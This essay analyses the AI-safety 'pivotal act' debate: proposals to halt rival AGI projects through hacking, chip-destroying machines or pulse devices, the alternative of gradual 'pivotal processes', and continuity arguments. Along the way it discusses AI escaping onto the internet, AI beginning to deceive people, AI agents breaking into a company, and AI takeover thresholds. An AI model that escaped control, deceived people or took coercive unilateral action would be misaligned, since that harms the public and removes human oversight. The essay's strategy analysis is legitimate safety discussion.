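Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) is about whether aiming for a pivotal act is wise. He considers a company that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, media campaigns or threats. He argues that this intention does harm years before the company can act on it.

The company has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations stop trusting it, and as it grows, its own staff begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it builds a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors who learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, have a reason to race. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might reasonably worry that such employees would leave with a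 copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

A gradual takeoff makes these drawbacks worse. A company might keep its intentions secret for a few months, but over several years employees leave, journalists ask questions and governments read emails. The company would face the drawbacks for the whole period and might never get an opportunity to act.

Critch accepts that if the first group to build safe AGI lets everyone else keep developing AGI, somebody will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group has to stop the others by itself. He argues that long before the group has AGI, it will have surprising capabilities that it can show to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

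John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, the world has not banned it, even though it makes far less money than AI. The events of 2026 partly support both researchers. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, heads of government took up AI safety, much as Critch would expect, but the accord American companies then signed was voluntary.

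Wentworth also complains that Critch lists the downsides of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thinks aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions.

That estimate probably leaves out most of the work. Another commenter asks what the company would do after destroying everyone's chips, since every government would then consider it an enemy and other people would start rebuilding the factories. To prevent this, the company would have to defeat the world's armies or persuade governments to obey it, and an AI that could do either safely might be nearly as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything. One reply suggests tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs indefinitely, but the commenter expects people to find a way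 around the machines' definition of a GPU. So acting alone may not be easier, even though the company doesn't have to persuade anyone beforehand.

Another reply is that a company's intentions hardly matter, because once it has an aligned AGI, it can ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk the company out of a pivotal act if that's a bad idea. This reply assumes that the company has aligned its AGI. It also doesn't address Critch's point about the years before then, when rivals can respond only to what the company seems to intend.

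Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country is developing one irresponsibly. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use these weapons.

### Processes can be coercive too

Critch's example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses that shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it. Critch considers the process safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to fear that one laboratory is about to change everything.

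In his reply, Yudkowsky asks who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asks whether drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He thinks the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. Dividing the work among 20 governments doesn't make it voluntary for other countries.

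Other commenters doubt that the immune system would work. One suspects that pulse devices of this kind still rely on explosives, so a false alarm would amount to firing a missile, possibly into Russia or China. Another points out that a detector may shut down every computer if it reacts quickly, or miss the rogue AI if it is cautious. Even a precise detector will fall behind the newest AI unless engineers keep updating it, and an attacker can then target those engineers.

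Critch offers the immune system only as a placeholder, so its flaws don't refute pivotal processes in general. The objection about coercion is harder to answer. A state can require shutdown equipment in its own data centres through ordinary regulation, but force becomes an issue when another state refuses and can build dangerous AI. Few states could do so at present, because advanced chips come from few places. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card could eventually be enough for dangerous AI, a process would have to extend to homes and small companies everywhere, and might be as coercive as the act it was meant to replace.

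### Kulveit and Bensinger on continuity

Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks many disagreements about AI safety come from a deep intuition about whether the world contains cliffs or only steep slopes. In *Continuity Assumptions*, he describes how people who expect a cliff tend to divide AI into weak systems, which can neither kill everyone nor help much, and strong systems, which can do both. They likewise divide actions into weak and pivotal ones. If there is only a slope, there will be systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is bad at it. Researchers could study it and stop training before it improved.

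Kulveit has also said that the term "pivotal act" introduces an "artificial and confusing discontinuity" into the range of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. He compares AI to a nuclear power station, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop a fault from spreading. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but nobody relies on such raids to make reactors safe.

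Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that assumptions about continuity are "about what's likely to happen, not about what's desirable". He claimed that good outcomes probably require a pivotal act, which could be true even if history is usually smooth and such acts are very unlikely.

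Bensinger is right that the rarity of heroic rescues doesn't show that nobody will need one. But he still has to show that somebody will, and for this he relies on a separate argument. He thinks AGI will be an invention with new kinds of thinking, not a larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, so he expects its arrival to be a sudden danger that people will have to respond to quickly.

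The response can be gradual even if the danger is sudden. A town can spend 20 years building a sea wall against a flood that arrives in one night. The premise about GPT-3 has also become less convincing since 2022, because later language models now do a large part of the research at the companies that make them. People who agree with Byrnes can still answer that the decisive invention has not been made yet.

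Kulveit suspects that one intuition explains why the same people expect new designs to arrive suddenly, individual systems to improve in jumps, and rescue to come from a dramatic act. Bensinger says these beliefs follow from one another. Kulveit also thinks people who are nearly certain of disaster will favour gambles. A plan that succeeds one time in five and kills everyone if it fails is a big improvement if the chance of survival without it is 5%, but terrible if that chance is 60%. Bensinger rejects the comparison to a gamble and thinks of a pivotal act as the particular key that fits a particular lock.

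Each of them gives the other's approach about a 2–5% chance of saving the world. Bensinger proposes that both sides keep discussing both approaches. He worries that if people treat talk of pivotal acts as villainous, nobody will have thought carefully about them in cases where one proves necessary.

Whether planning for pivotal acts is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that one will be necessary. Suppose that open planning makes rivals more fearful, and so lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point when no pivotal act is necessary. If there is a 50% chance that one is necessary, planning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival when one is necessary by more than one point. At 10%, the increase has to be more than nine points, and at 3%, more than 32. Scholarly discussion probably does much less harm than a company's secret preparations, so someone could reasonably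 support the discussion and oppose the preparations.

Bensinger also warns against judging safety only by whether a project itself causes harm. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that faulty tests might have caused, but the lack of tests did much more damage. Similarly, a careful AI company that waits for a committee's approval is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may leave time for a reckless competitor to cause one.

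### Danger before usefulness

A continuous takeoff helps only if AI becomes useful enough to protect people before it becomes dangerous enough to kill them. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes the threshold at which an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone from the threshold at which people and their AI could carry out a pivotal act. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky expects AI to reach the dangerous threshold first, even in a slow takeoff.

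In a hypothetical example, AI's ability to cause a catastrophe and its ability to prevent one both double every year, and each becomes decisive when it reaches 100.

| Year | Ability to cause a catastrophe | Ability to prevent one, starting at 20 | Ability to prevent one, starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | 160 | 320 | 80 |
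| 5 | 320 | 640 | 160 |

All three columns rise smoothly. AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe after about 3.3 years. If its protective ability starts at 20, that ability becomes decisive a year earlier, which gives people a year to use it. If it starts at 5, it becomes decisive a year too late.

Slower progress therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. If both abilities doubled every two years instead of every year, people would have two years to prepare if protection came first, or two years of exposure if danger did. When danger comes first, slowing down is not enough by itself. Developers have to stop before they reach the dangerous level, or people have to use the extra time to find protection that doesn't depend on more powerful AI.

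The many small contributions Christiano describes could change the order in which AI reaches these abilities. The table assumes that an ability of 100 is always enough for a catastrophe. Suppose that better security, stockpiled vaccines and similar measures raise the required level by 50% every year. AI then takes about eight years to reach it instead of 3.3, and even the slower protective ability becomes decisive more than three years before that. Together, these improvements would do what people wanted a pivotal act to do, though no single one is pivotal.

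The weakness of this reply is that an attacker can choose among many methods. The same commenter lists several, including nanotechnology, engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and tricking states into nuclear war. People would probably survive one gap in their defences, except perhaps against nanotechnology, but two or three might be fatal. If there are seven methods and defenders have an independent 90% chance of blocking each in time, the chance that at least two remain unblocked is about 15%. If defenders have an 80% chance of blocking each, that chance rises to about 42%.

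Defenders also work under limits that a hostile AI can ignore. For example, a military might have to give an AI access to the source code of its nuclear command systems to find their flaws, which few officers would allow. Laws would restrict defenders, and governments would have to pay for protection against dangers nobody had seen yet.

In the same discussion, Kulveit asks whether people could drop the language of pivotal acts and aim for a path on which no single AI can ever kill everyone. No AI can do so today, so the task would be to keep it that way. The commenter wants that too but doubts it is realistic.

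The commenter also imagines an AI that improves continuously from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would leave hardly any time to act. Kulveit answers that developers could notice and stop the training. The commenter expects competition to prevent them from stopping, even if the change takes a year or two.

A reader of the EA Forum copy of *Continuity Assumptions* mentions a stricter mathematical condition, Lipschitz continuity, which sets a maximum rate of change. This is closer to what a planner needs. If AI can improve by at most L points a month and a government takes m months to respond, the government has to start responding while AI is still at least L × m points below the dangerous level. Ordinary continuity sets no maximum rate, so the government can't use it to calculate a safe margin.

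The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether AI will be able to cause a catastrophe before it can help prevent one. AI agents had broken into a real company by July, while GPT-6 Astra reportedly underperformed on safety research tasks, which fits the order that worries Yudkowsky. But the break-in was far from a catastrophe, and companies were already using similar systems to find and repair security flaws. The order may also differ between fields, so AI could become useful enough to defend computers in time but not to stop an engineered biological virus.

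### What the definition allows

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act covers any action with a large enough effect in the very long run, without reference to force, secrecy, speed or the number of people involved. Most people in this debate nevertheless assume that the act is sudden and that one actor carries it out. The word "action" suggests an agent, but that agent could be a parliament or an alliance.

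Kulveit reads the term more narrowly. He thinks it excludes, for instance, a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. Another commenter asks whether a web forum comment would be a pivotal act if it shifted the discussion and eventually led to a solution. Judged by its effects alone, it might be, but nobody could have planned around it. The definition therefore helps with planning only for actions whose effects somebody could foresee.

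Four cases show how much the definition leaves open:

| Case | When it would make a lasting difference | Who has to act | Does it need a clean moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty against building superintelligence | If it holds until people know how to build it safely | Every state able to build it | No |
| Verified controls on chips | If dangerous AI still needs more chips than anyone can hide | Chipmaking states and data centre owners | No |
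| One state's attack on its rivals' projects | If the state can keep them from rebuilding | One state | Yes |
| A hundred small security improvements | Only in combination | Many companies and public agencies | No |

A treaty could be pivotal on Arbital's definition, even though only the signing would be sudden. Diplomats might take years to negotiate it, and inspectors would have to enforce it for decades. Chip controls are a clearer example of a pivotal process, because they consist of thousands of inspections and licensing decisions. The state that attacks its rivals is closest to the usual picture of a pivotal act, and it is the only case that depends on conditions a gradual takeoff makes hard to meet.

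The hundred improvements are the hardest case. Arbital counts raising the share of good outcomes from 10% to 90% as pivotal, but not raising it from 50% to 51%. If a hundred security measures each add 0.8 percentage points, together they raise the share from 10% to 90%, but each adds less than the one-point increase that Arbital excludes. If one government planned and paid for all hundred, we could call the programme a pivotal act. If a hundred agencies each carried out one of the measures independently, we probably couldn't, although the world would be equally safe.

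The contributions might also depend on one another. A sea wall with one gap keeps out very little water, so whoever fills the gap seems to have saved the town. People might later call the last security measure pivotal even though it was no more important than the other 99.

### The versions that survive

The argument most weakens the version of a pivotal act in which a company surprises the world. That version still requires a clean moment for decisive action, which probably means a late jump in capability at a single laboratory. The company would also need an AI it can trust and a plan for the years it gains. These requirements make it a poor basis for a strategy, though a breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects could make it viable again.

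A state has better prospects than a company, but it would still have to hold back nuclear-armed rivals for years without provoking a war. Its own people would also need some protection from leaders who used the same power against them.

A discovery could be pivotal without anyone being overpowered. The best case would be a method that made safe AI as cheap and capable as unsafe AI, since most developers would then have little reason to refuse it. AI would have to become good enough at research to find such a method before it became too dangerous to use. People would also still have to deal with anyone who deliberately misused AI. Bensinger's preferred example, like Arbital's, relies on fast simulations of human thinkers. The simulations could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene against particular ones, which would destroy much less than burning every GPU. But somebody would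 still have to give them the authority to intervene, or let them take it.

Critch's emergency powers amount to a pivotal act that governments prepare openly and hope never to use. For the powers to work, officials must detect a runaway AI while they can still shut it down, and other states must believe that the equipment is for emergencies. Those states are more likely to believe it if several governments have to approve its use, but each additional approval takes time.

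A negotiated agreement does not need a clean moment, but it does need the states that could build dangerous AI to prefer a shared limit to a race, and inspectors who can check compliance. It becomes much weaker if dangerous AI gets cheap enough to build in secret.

However takeoff goes, the idea is also still useful for asking what safe end any plan implies. Kulveit would rather abandon the term, but he agrees that the question is worth asking. Cotra's plan, for instance, might stretch the transition to 10 or 20 years. After that, either people will have made advanced AI safe enough for anyone to build, or somebody will still have to stop those who would build it badly.
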